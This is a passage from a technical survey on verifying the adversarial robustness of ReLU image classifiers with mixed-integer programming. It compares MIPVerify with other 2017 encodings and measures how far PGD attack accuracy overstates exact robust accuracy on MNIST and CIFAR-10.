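| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | stable after the linear program |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | gets a binary variable |

At ε = 1 the ReLU is stable, but neither method can prove it, so the solver has to handle an unnecessary binary variable.

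The savings are considerable on a real network. The convolutional MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues used most has 4,804 ReLUs. Interval arithmetic is already exact for the 3,136 in the first layer. Bounding each of the other 1,668 from both sides with linear programs would mean solving more than 3,300 programs per image.

The same bounds help at the output. An adversary succeeds if any wrong label beats the correct one, so the program must represent the largest of the wrong scores, and a maximum is not linear either. MIPVerify gives each wrong label i, with score sᵢ, a binary variable aᵢ, requires exactly one of these to be 1, and imposes on the maximum t

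t ≥ sᵢ and t ≤ sᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lower bound on sᵢ and Uᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other wrong labels. If aᵢ is 1, t equals sᵢ. If aᵢ is 0, the right-hand side is at least Uᵢ and imposes no restriction. But a label cannot win if its upper bound is below the lower bound of some other label, and MIPVerify drops all such labels before the search.

Sometimes the ranges of a network's output scores are enough to prove that no permitted change to the input produces a wrong label. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) let an adversary alter a block of 5 × 10 pixels in the corner of an image of a handwritten 5. Over all permitted changes, the score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other score could exceed 5.71, so the network always labels the image correctly.

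### Five linear programs for the example network

If the bounds do not determine whether the network is robust, the solver uses branch and bound, which replaces the mixed-integer program with a series of linear programs. The first is the relaxation of the whole problem, whose smallest margin is never above the true one. If that value is positive, the network is robust at this input. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU whose a is fractional in the solution, then solves the relaxation once with a = 0 and once with a = 1.

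Bunel and colleagues point out that verification needs only the sign of the minimum margin, so the search can discard any branch with a positive lower bound and stop as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin. It can also discard any branch whose constraints contradict each other.

For the toy network at ε = 1, the search takes five linear programs:

| Linear program | Phases fixed so far | Lower bound on m | What follows |
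|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −0.5 | split ReLU 1 |
| 2 | ReLU 1 inactive | 0.5 | branch settled |
| 3 | ReLU 1 active | −0.5 | split ReLU 2 |
| 4 | ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive | 0.5 | branch settled |
| 5 | both active | 0.5 | branch settled |

In the first program, the relaxed limits are r₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2 and r₂ ≤ 1 + z₂/2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, it follows that r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2 + x₁ ≤ 3. Hence m ≥ −0.5, which is tighter than the interval bound of −1.5 but still leaves robustness undecided. The solver returns a solution with x₁ = 1, where the real margin is 0.5, so it is not an adversarial example.

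With ReLU 1 inactive, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is at most 2, so m ≥ 0.5. With ReLU 1 active, r₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the relaxation still allows impossible values of r₂. At (1, 1) it allows r₂ = 1 when the real output is 0, so the bound stays at −0.5. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing l and u after each split often helps. Doing so would not help here, because z₂ can still be anything from −2 to 2 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Splitting ReLU 2 makes r₂ exact as well. If ReLU 2 is inactive, the outputs add up to r₁, which is at most 2. If it is active, they add up to 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Every branch therefore has a margin of at least 0.5, which proves robustness.

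Checking all four combinations of phases, as in the previous section, would have taken only four linear programs. Branch and bound saves work in larger networks, where it can discard a branch long before fixing every phase. Settling a branch with k ReLUs still unsplit covers up to 2ᵏ combinations at once.

The number of splits also depends on the radius. At ε = 0.8, the first relaxation gives m ≥ 0.1, so the search ends there. At ε = 1.3, the search also ends after one program if the solver runs the network on the input that the relaxation returns. Every solution of that relaxation lies on the right-hand edge of the square, where the real margin is −0.1, so the returned input is a counterexample. The hard radii lie between these two values, where the network is robust but the relaxation is too loose to prove it.

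### Shorter proofs of the same fact

One way to prove the toy network robust at ε = 1 without branching is to ask only whether any input within that radius is misclassified, as Tjeng and colleagues do. The condition r₁ + r₂ ≥ 2.5 then becomes a constraint. Combined with the bounds, it requires each output to be at least 0.5, as in Reluplex. Since r₁ ≤ 2a₁, a₁ must be at least 0.25, and because a₁ is binary, it must be 1. The same argument gives a₂ = 1, and the one remaining linear program has no solution.

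The other way is to add constraints. The limit r₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2 is the best possible given only the range of z₁, but the solver can also use the facts that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and that each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. These facts imply that r₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and, by the same reasoning, that r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, so a single linear program is enough to show that m ≥ 0.5.

Tjeng and colleagues mention that such constraints would tighten their encoding. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an extended formulation that contains them all but needs extra variables and constraints for each ReLU, in proportion to its number of inputs. A ReLU connected to every pixel of an MNIST image has 784 inputs. Even with this formulation, the relaxation of a whole network can mix ReLU phases that never occur together, so the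 solver may still have to branch.

### Other encodings from 2017

Four other groups published mixed-integer encodings of ReLU networks in the same year. Most of them used the standard big-M method, which puts a single large constant M where MIPVerify has −l and u. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, required only that M be "sufficiently large". Using Gurobi, they proved that a small network for balancing a pole on a cart scores the right direction of push well above the wrong one for every position and speed in a range.

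A large M is valid, but it makes the relaxation nearly useless. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, give the example of a ReLU with M = 1,000 and an output of 1. The relaxed binary variable can be as low as 0.001, even though the ReLU is active. When many variables take such values, the solver has little information for choosing where to split next.

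Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, kept M small with interval arithmetic and dropped the binary variables of stable ReLUs. They also tightened the bounds with small mixed-integer programs that encoded a couple of preceding layers, and set the solver to split the early layers first. One query on a digit classifier with 200 ReLUs hit the one-hour limit both with M = 10,000 and with interval bounds, but took 66 seconds with the tighter bounds and the new splitting order. Some easy queries on a smaller classifier slowed from 0.3 seconds to almost 19, because computing the bounds took longer than the whole search had before.

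Dutta and colleagues also used one M for both sides, but their tool, Sherlock, combines the solver with gradient search. It first follows the gradient to quickly find an input where the network's output is high. A mixed-integer program then checks whether any permitted input beats that output by more than a small tolerance. If one does, the gradient search resumes from there, and if none does, the tool has proved an upper limit on the output. On six networks with two inputs and up to 1,500 ReLUs, Sherlock found the output range within ten minutes each time, whereas Reluplex failed to do so within an hour on four of them.

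Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, came closest to MIPVerify's encoding, with separate limits for the positive and negative sides of each ReLU. They stated the two phases as logical conditions ("if this variable is 1, the output is 0") and left the solver to convert them into inequalities. Not every solver accepts such conditions, so *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) had to convert its own conditions to big-M form for SYMPHONY, and warns that the speed can depend on how tight M is.

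Fischetti and Jo tightened the bounds layer by layer, solving one mixed-integer program for each side of each ReLU. On an MNIST network with 54 ReLUs, the solver then found the provably smallest adversarial change within five minutes in 98% of cases, up from 24% with its own bounds. The average time fell from 263 to 44 seconds. These times exclude the tightening, which is needed only once per network because the bounds hold for every possible image.

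These small programs give valid bounds even if the solver stops early. While a solver maximises z, it maintains a proven upper bound on the answer, which falls as the search goes on. The current upper bound can serve as u, though it may be loose. Tjeng and colleagues recognise this, whereas Cheng and colleagues believed that the solver had to finish. Fischetti and Jo had already stopped the solver early in this way when a bound took more than five minutes.

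Mixed-integer encodings have uses besides verification. Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024) list several in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program*, including counting a network's linear regions and identifying its critical neurons.

### What each improvement is worth

None of the four groups had released their code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not run the rival verifiers. Instead, they removed one feature at a time from their own. They tested on the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. This version was trained with a method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong rather than adversarially. The method minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which tends to produce networks that are easy to verify. All times are averages per image.

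| Version of the verifier | Finding bounds | Search | Total | Linear programs in the search | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.5 s | 1.9 | none |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.8 s | 1.9 | none |
| No restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 58 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| No asymmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The complete verifier spent about 98% of its time finding bounds. For more than 95% of the images, it did not branch, and the worst case took 1,387 linear programs. On an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the verifier also did not branch on the median image, but the average rose to 750 linear programs.

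Progressive tightening roughly halves the time spent finding bounds and leaves the search unchanged, because it skips only unnecessary work.

The restricted input domain matters more. The complete verifier computes l and u over the perturbation set of the image in question. The version without this feature computes them over all possible images and adds the limit ε only afterwards. Computing the bounds over all images takes 3,593 seconds, which the table omits because it is done only once per network. Spread over the 10,000 test images, it would add about 0.4 seconds to each. The main slowdown is in the search. The toy network has two stable ReLUs and a minimum margin of 0.1 around the input (1, 0) at ε = 0.2. With bounds computed over the larger square from −1.2 to 1.2, both ReLUs count as unstable, and the first relaxation gives only m ≥ −1.1.

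Asymmetric bounds make the largest difference. Without them, the encoding replaces both −l and u with the larger of the two, M. For a ReLU whose input lies between −9 and 1, the relaxation with separate bounds allows an output of at most 0.9 when the input is 0. With M = 9 on both sides, it allows 4.5, although the real output can never exceed 1. Most of the added time goes into finding bounds rather than searching, probably because the linear programs that bound a layer contain the relaxed ReLUs of the layers before it. A loose relaxation therefore produces loose bounds, which make the next relaxation looser still. At 4,598 seconds per image, the full test set would take almost a year and a half without asymmetric bounds, compared with about ten hours for the complete verifier.

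Based on these results, Tjeng and colleagues expect their verifier to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three that use a single M, and at least ten times faster than that of Fischetti and Jo. The ablation is only indirect evidence for this, because removing a feature from MIPVerify does not reproduce a rival tool. It leaves out the rivals' own techniques, such as Sherlock's gradient search and the branching order of Cheng and colleagues.

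### Minimum distortion and the comparison with Reluplex

Where Carlini and colleagues needed a binary search to find a minimum distortion, a mixed-integer program can minimise the distance directly. For the l∞ distance, it needs one new variable d that is at least as large as the change to any pixel in either direction:

minimise d subject to d ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and d ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j, with x′ misclassified.

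The solver minimises d, so d ends up equal to the largest change. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts MIPVerify, which minimises d, with NSVerify, a tool based on Lomuscio and Maganti's work that looks for any counterexample without minimising anything.

The L1 distance works the same way, with a separate variable for each pixel, and the program minimises their sum. This adds 784 continuous variables for an MNIST image but no binary ones. Carlini and colleagues had added 784 ReLUs for the same purpose. Because the inequalities are linear, Reluplex could in principle have used them instead of those ReLUs.

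MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on the l∞ task for small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex running times from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* rather than measuring them on their own machine. Different hardware could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of a hundred or more. The exact distances also showed that the best l∞ radius proven by the incomplete verifiers of the time was less than half the true minimum distortion.

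Part of MIPVerify's speed comes from Gurobi, a commercial product. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test on the certifiably trained network with two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK, and kept the encoding the same:

| Solver | Mean time per image | Verified accuracy | Upper bound on exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.5 s | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| Cbc | 18.9 s | 95.18% | 95.70% |
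| GLPK | 35.8 s | 92.70% | 96.50% |

All three solvers worked on the same problem, so with unlimited time they should reach the same answer. Within the limit of 1,200 seconds per image, only Gurobi decided every case. Cbc left about 0.5% of images undecided, and GLPK almost 4%. With GLPK, the verifier found fewer adversarial examples than the PGD attack, which reduced the network's accuracy to 95.89%.

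## How far true robustness fell below the attack estimate

MIPVerify was fast enough to check a whole test set, so Tjeng and colleagues could compare an adversarially trained network's PGD accuracy with its exact robust accuracy. On their smallest network, the two differed by less than one percentage point. In 2018, some of the same researchers made the comparison at larger radii and found a difference of more than ten points.

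### PGD accuracy and exact robust accuracy side by side

Tjeng and colleagues checked two MNIST networks trained with PGD. One has two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and the solver decided all 10,000 test images within the time limit. The other is the convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs mentioned earlier, where the solver timed out on 3% of the images.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, used the same verifier on their own convolutional networks. They combined adversarial training with several changes that speed up verification, chiefly a regularizer (an extra term in the training loss) that rewards stable ReLUs. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 means two steps on the usual 0 to 255 colour scale.

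The first two rows below come from Tjeng and colleagues, and the other five from Xiao and colleagues. Training for all seven networks also included a penalty on the size of their weights.

| Data, ε | Network and training | Attack; solver limit per image | Accuracy without attack | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2 × 200 ReLUs; PGD at ε = 0.15 | PGD; 1,200 s | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
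| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional; PGD at ε = 0.1 | PGD; 1,200 s | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional; PGD at ε = 0.1, stability regularizer | 40-step PGD; 120 s | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% | 17–18% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | the same, at ε = 0.2 | 40-step PGD; 120 s | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.79–89.98% | 39–40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | the same, at ε = 0.3 | 40-step PGD; 120 s | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% | 66–68% |
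| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | the same, at ε = 2/255 | 40-step PGD; 120 s | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93–47.79% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same, at ε = 8/255 | 40-step PGD; 120 s | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27–22.74% | 23–32% |

An image counts as vulnerable in the last column if the network classifies it correctly when nobody has altered it but misclassifies it somewhere in the perturbation set. With C for the accuracy without an attack, P for PGD accuracy and R for exact robust accuracy, the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed is

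(P − R) / (C − R).

This leaves out images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Where the solver gives only a range for R, the share is a range too.

On the small network, PGD found an adversarial example for seven of every eight vulnerable images and missed 71. This error is modest, and relying on PGD would have led to much the same conclusion about the network.

The range for the convolutional network in the second row is too wide to be very useful. Nearly all the images that the solver decided after PGD had failed to find an attack were robust, but the 300 undecided images may not follow the same pattern. Solvers tend to have difficulty when the smallest margin is close to zero, and such images could be either robust or vulnerable.

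For the MNIST networks of Xiao and colleagues, the solver narrowed true robust accuracy to a range about one percentage point wide or less. At ε = 0.3, the network's error rate is about 8% under PGD, but its true error rate is between 18.3% and 19.3%. Among the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, PGD found adversarial examples for 528 and missed them for at least 1,035 others.

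The gap grows with ε on both datasets, although on CIFAR-10 the ranges for the missed share overlap. Across the three regularized MNIST networks, the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed rises from about 17% at ε = 0.1 to at least 66% at ε = 0.3, while the average number of unstable ReLUs per image stays nearly constant (101, 108 and 102 at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). This suggests that the gap does not grow because larger perturbation sets contain more unstable ReLUs, which would make the loss surface more irregular.

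### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues looked into the missed examples on four networks for which the solver had decided every image. These were certifiably trained with the method of Kolter and Wong, so the results may not carry over in full to adversarially trained networks. The architecture is the same convolutional one, and each network was tested at the radius it had been trained for:

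| ε | Accuracy without attack | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

Each network's vulnerable images were grouped by minimum distortion into bins 0.01 wide, and PGD was run on each image from a single random starting point. PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. At the same minimum distortion, networks trained for a larger radius were harder to attack.

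Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the basins of attraction, the regions from which PGD reaches an adversarial example. If the nearest example is far inside the perturbation set, much of the set is likely to be adversarial and the basins should be large. If it is just inside the limit, the adversarial region may be tiny, with a small basin around it. This is only an intuition, and it can fail. In the toy network of the first section, adversarial points filled only 2% of the square at ε = 1.3, yet their basin covered three quarters of it. A small adversarial region is hard for PGD to reach only if the gradient elsewhere leads away from it.

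A network with one input x can show such a case. Suppose the nominal input is 0 and the margin is

- 1 + x/2 for x up to 0.8;
- 1.4 − 3.5(x − 0.8) for larger x.

Two ReLUs are enough to produce this margin over the range needed. The margin falls to zero at x = −2 and x = 1.2, so the minimum distortion is 1.2. PGD reduces the margin at each step, so it moves left from any point below 0.8 and right from any point above it.

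| ε | Share of starting points from which PGD succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 19% |
| 1.6 | 25% |
| 1.9 | 29% |
| 2.1 | 100% |

When ε is just above 1.2, most runs go left and end at −ε, where the margin is still positive. Once ε passes 2, both ends have adversarial examples and every run succeeds. At ε = 1.3, ten restarts would all fail about one time in eight. This failure is harder to notice than the one in the flat triangle of the earlier toy network, because the loss rises at every step and the gradient never vanishes.

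Because PGD can miss adversarial examples near ε, Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could fool an evaluation by training a network so that as many images as possible have their nearest adversarial example just inside the permitted radius. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

Adversarial training could drift in this direction unintentionally. While PGD can find an adversarial example for a training image, the loss pushes that example farther from the image. If PGD starts to miss the example while it is still just within ε, training stops pushing it too early. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing should then help. The small network in the first row of the main table, trained at 0.15 and tested at 0.1, does have a smaller share of misses than the regularized convolutional network trained and tested at 0.1, but this is weak evidence because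 the two networks differ in many other ways.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) examines in detail one adversarial example that PGD missed. The network was also certifiably trained, using interval arithmetic to bound its scores over the perturbation set and minimising the loss at the worst scores within those bounds. The network classified an MNIST test image of a handwritten 8 correctly even after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, with ε = 0.1. A mixed-integer solver then found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify the image as a 2.

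To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss over the plane through the original image, the best point PGD had found and the solver's adversarial example. In that plane, the adversarial region occupied only a corner of the perturbation set. They argue that PGD can bounce between the edges of the set without settling in such a corner unless its step size shrinks enough. The gradient was also misleading, because over much of the plane it pointed towards the harmless point PGD had found, much as it points left over most of the one-input example. Smaller steps would address the bouncing, but overcoming the misleading gradient requires a better starting point or a search that does not depend on the local gradient.

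### What a stronger attack recovers

A 40-step attack can miss adversarial examples that a longer gradient search finds. On the network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.3, more steps and restarts lowered PGD accuracy by almost four points. An equal drop for the regularized network at ε = 0.3 would still have left a gap of at least six points. The two networks might have responded differently to the stronger attack, but this comparison suggests that a weak attack explains part of the gap and probably not all of it.

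Gowal and colleagues provide a harder test of PGD, because their standard attack used 200 steps and ten restarts. One of these networks, trained with intervals at ε = 0.4, classifies 98.34% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly. They tested it at three radii:

| ε | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.10% | 95.52% | at most 21% |
| 0.3 | 93.88% | 91.95% | at most 30% |
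| 0.4 | 89.66% | 85.12% | at most 34% |

The last column gives only upper limits because Gowal and colleagues count every undecided image as an error. If few images were undecided, PGD missed a considerable share of the vulnerable ones, and that share grew with the radius for the same network.

On other networks, the stronger attack's estimate was very close to the true robustness. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with a later version of the Kolter and Wong method. At ε = 0.3, one such network had a PGD accuracy of 73.84% and a verified accuracy of 73.08%, so PGD missed at most 6% of the vulnerable images. The corresponding figure in Tjeng and colleagues' table is 21%. These are different networks, but the contrast suggests that extra steps and restarts can find many of the vulnerable images that a simpler attack misses. It also shows that the remaining gap depends heavily on the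 training method.

Attacks that minimise distance make similar errors. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) compared the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack with exact Euclidean distances, obtained without a mixed-integer solver. Any input lies in a region where no ReLU switches, so the network is linear there and a formula gives the distance to the decision boundary. If that distance is smaller than the distance to the edge of the region, no closer adversarial example can exist, and the formula gives the minimum distortion.

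The same reasoning applies to the toy network with two ReLUs under the l∞ distance. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs are active and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which reaches zero after a change of 0.25. A ReLU can switch only after a change of 0.5, so the minimum distortion is exactly 0.25. At (0, 0), the method gives no result because the input lies on the boundary between regions.

For most ordinary networks the regions are too small for this to work. Croce and colleagues trained their networks with a regularizer that enlarges the regions and pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. On a network for German traffic signs with one hidden layer, they found the exact distance for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner distance was at least 10% too large on 18.5% of the test images, at least 20% too large on 9.1%, and 235% too large in the worst case. The attack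 took about 4.5 hours, while computing the exact distances and lower bounds for the remaining images took less than half an hour. This network was not adversarially trained, so the figures show what gradient search can miss in general and cannot be added to the gaps in the main table.

Croce and Hein (2018) use the same geometry for an attack in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimising directly over the linear regions instead of following a gradient. In the first toy network, a search of the right-hand triangle would find an adversarial example however flat the loss is on the left. Croce and Hein argue that their attack is therefore harder to defeat with defences that exploit the way gradient attacks work.

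*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a general scheme that either finds an adversarial example within a radius γδ or certifies that none exists within the smaller radius δ, where γ is at least 1. For networks with a single layer of ReLUs, the paper builds an attack based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and compares it with PGD on MNIST. An example found at a distance between δ and γδ does not show that the image is vulnerable at δ. Since PGD tends to miss examples close to the limit, an attack needs a γ very close to 1 to settle those cases.

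Given enough time, a complete verifier finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so it can also serve as an attack. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found one for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some others. With a short time limit, however, the solver can do worse than PGD. On Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network without the stability regularizer, tested at ε = 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 31.28%. The solver, limited to 120 seconds per image, gave an upper bound on robust accuracy of only 33.46% because it ran out of time on about a quarter of the test set. Combining the adversarial examples from both methods gives the best upper bound. Branch and bound can also be used to search for counterexamples without trying to complete a proof. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a framework for such attacks.

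The solver results are consistent with the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about gradient attacks, because a mixed-integer solver does not rely on gradients. But the image of the 8 is an adversarial example that extensive gradient search did not find, and Mądry and colleagues could not rule out such examples.

### How much the added regularization explains

The largest gaps come from networks with a stability regularizer, so the regularizer itself might have made them harder for PGD. Xiao and colleagues trained a control network for each radius, which has all the other changes but not this one. The gap below is PGD accuracy minus exact robust accuracy, in percentage points:

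| MNIST, ε | Gap without the stability regularizer | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 to 3.54 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 2.43 to 6.69 | 3.16 to 3.35 |
| 0.3 | 7.81 to 13.65 | 10.35 to 11.37 |

In every row, the range for the control network includes the range for the regularized one, so the regularizer may have had no effect on the gap or may have narrowed it. At ε = 0.3, the regularizer can account for at most about 3.6 of the 10 or 11 points.

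There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that stable ReLUs make adversarial examples harder to find. If every ReLU were stable over the perturbation set, all the scores would be linear there. The difference between the correct score and any one wrong score would then fall fastest in the same direction everywhere, so PGD aimed at that wrong label would easily reach the worst point. PGD could still fail if it used the usual loss for all labels together, because different wrong labels can lead the search to different corners. Attacking each wrong label separately would fix this, so any such misses reflect a poor choice of attack. Real networks keep some unstable ReLUs, but a regularizer that removes most of them should, if anything, make the gradient more reliable.

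The effect of the other changes on the gap is harder to isolate. Even the control networks have a penalty on the size of their weights, and Xiao and colleagues also removed weights close to zero and ReLUs that rarely changed phase. Without any of these changes, the solver left 77 of the first 100 test images undecided at ε = 0.1, with a limit of one hour per image. It proved 19 robust and found adversarial examples or misclassifications for the other 4.

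Croce and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a wider range of data. They applied adversarial training alone to a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs and to a small convolutional network. For comparison, they trained the same architectures with both adversarial training and their regularizer for larger linear regions. Besides MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they used Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey images of clothing. They took the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and ran the mixed-integer solver for up to 120 seconds per image:

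| Data, ε | Architecture | Exact robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | Exact robust accuracy, with the regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | one hidden layer | 1.0–90.0% | 85.9–86.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | 0–97.0% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | one hidden layer | 4.5–70.5% | 65.2–68.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | 27.0–78.5% | 69.3–73.4% |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | one hidden layer | 51.5–65.5% | 64.6–66.9% |
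| Traffic signs, 4/255 | convolutional | 19.0–70.5% | 61.6–61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | convolutional | 11.5–47.5% | 45.8–52.1% |

The lower ends combine proofs from the solver and an incomplete verifier. The upper ends combine adversarial examples from PGD, the solver and Croce and Hein's region-based attack, so they do not show how many adversarial examples PGD alone missed.

For adversarial training alone, the ranges are too wide to show much about how robust the networks are. On the convolutional MNIST network, three kinds of attack together could not lower accuracy below 97%, but two kinds of proof together did not prove any image robust. The regularized network has an exact robust accuracy of 96.4%, so the network trained only adversarially may be slightly more robust than that or far less. The CIFAR-10 row is almost as uninformative, although there the attacks lowered accuracy from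 about 73% to 47.5%. For Euclidean perturbations, Croce and colleagues left out the mixed-integer solver because it ran out of time on almost every image.

Exact results therefore exist mainly for networks made easier to verify. The evidence that PGD misses many examples at ε = 0.3 comes from networks with small or sparse weights, though it does not depend on the stability regularizer. These solvers could not determine whether PGD misses a similar share on a network with adversarial training alone.

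### Comparing networks by PGD accuracy

An error of ten points would matter less if it were the same for every network, because PGD accuracy would then still rank them correctly. The results of Gowal and colleagues show that the error varies widely. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, three networks compare as follows:

| Training | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 93.88% | 91.95–93.88% |
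| PGD with the stability regularizer | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% |
| Later Kolter and Wong method | 73.84% | 73.08–73.84% |

Under PGD, the network trained with intervals leads the adversarially trained one by less than two points, but its exact lead is more than ten. The adversarially trained network leads the third network by 18 points under PGD but by only 7 to 9 points under exact verification. The three networks happen to rank in the same order by both measures. However, the attacks were not equally strong. Xiao and colleagues used 40 steps on their network, while Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps and ten restarts on the other two. A stronger attack would probably have revealed more of the gap between PGD and exact accuracy.

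Certifiable training tends to leave a smaller gap, perhaps because it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. An adversarially trained network can lower its training loss by making PGD miss adversarial examples, but this does not lower the upper bound. Even so, PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.4 for the certifiably trained networks of Tjeng and colleagues.

None of these three would rank first by PGD accuracy alone. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network following Mądry and colleagues, with PGD at ε = 0.4 and no regularizer. At ε = 0.3, it classified 96.27% of the digits correctly under their strong attack, but their solver could not establish any useful lower bound on its robust accuracy within ten minutes per image.

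## Why adversarial training makes verification easier

Complete verifiers struggle with adversarially trained networks, but they prove even less about ordinary ones. Carlini and colleagues noticed the difference while they were measuring minimum distortions with Reluplex. Out of 90 image-target pairs, Reluplex finished this many within its time limit:

| Distance | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
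|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 38 | 81 |
| L1 | 6 | 64 |

For l∞, Reluplex finished 35 pairs on both networks, 46 only on the adversarially trained network, and 3 only on the ordinary one. The pairs are not independent, because they come from ten images and one network of each kind, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

It is surprising that the adversarially trained network is easier to verify, because its adversarial examples lie farther from the original inputs. The binary search therefore needs about eight queries instead of six, and each query covers a larger ball. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were still looking into why verification was easier.

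### The same comparison on larger networks

Croce and colleagues also ran their attacks and verifiers on ordinary networks with the same architectures as their adversarially trained ones. The table shows how many images survived every attack on the ordinary network and what share of the survivors the verifiers proved robust on each network.

| Data, ε | Architecture | Survived attacks, ordinary | Survivors proved, ordinary | Survivors proved, adversarially trained |
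|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | one hidden layer | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | one hidden layer | 0% | – | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | 4% | 0% | 34% |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | one hidden layer | 39% | 59% | 79% |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | convolutional | 37% | 1% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | convolutional | 9% | 0% | 24% |

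Adversarial training makes robustness easier to prove. The proved share rose in five of the six rows that allow a comparison. But in six of the seven rows, the verifiers left more images undecided on the adversarially trained network, because attacks had already settled most images on the ordinary one. An attack cannot settle a minimum-distortion search in this way, since the search always needs a proof that no adversarial example lies closer.

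Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the few inputs that survive on an ordinary network are an unusual sample. Many of them probably have their nearest adversarial example close to the radius, where solvers tend to take longest.

### Sparser weights

One explanation is that adversarial training pushes many weights towards zero. The argument is exact for a linear classifier with the score f(x) = w·x + b, where a positive score is correct. The adversary changes each pixel j by some δⱼ between −ε and ε, which changes the score by the sum of all wⱼδⱼ. The worst choice is δⱼ = −ε·sign(wⱼ), because every term is then −ε|wⱼ| and cannot go any lower. The score falls by

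ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the loss at the score w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁, which it can only do by keeping the L1 norm small. Xiao and colleagues, who give this derivation, call it equivalent to an L1 penalty, a standard way to make weights sparse.

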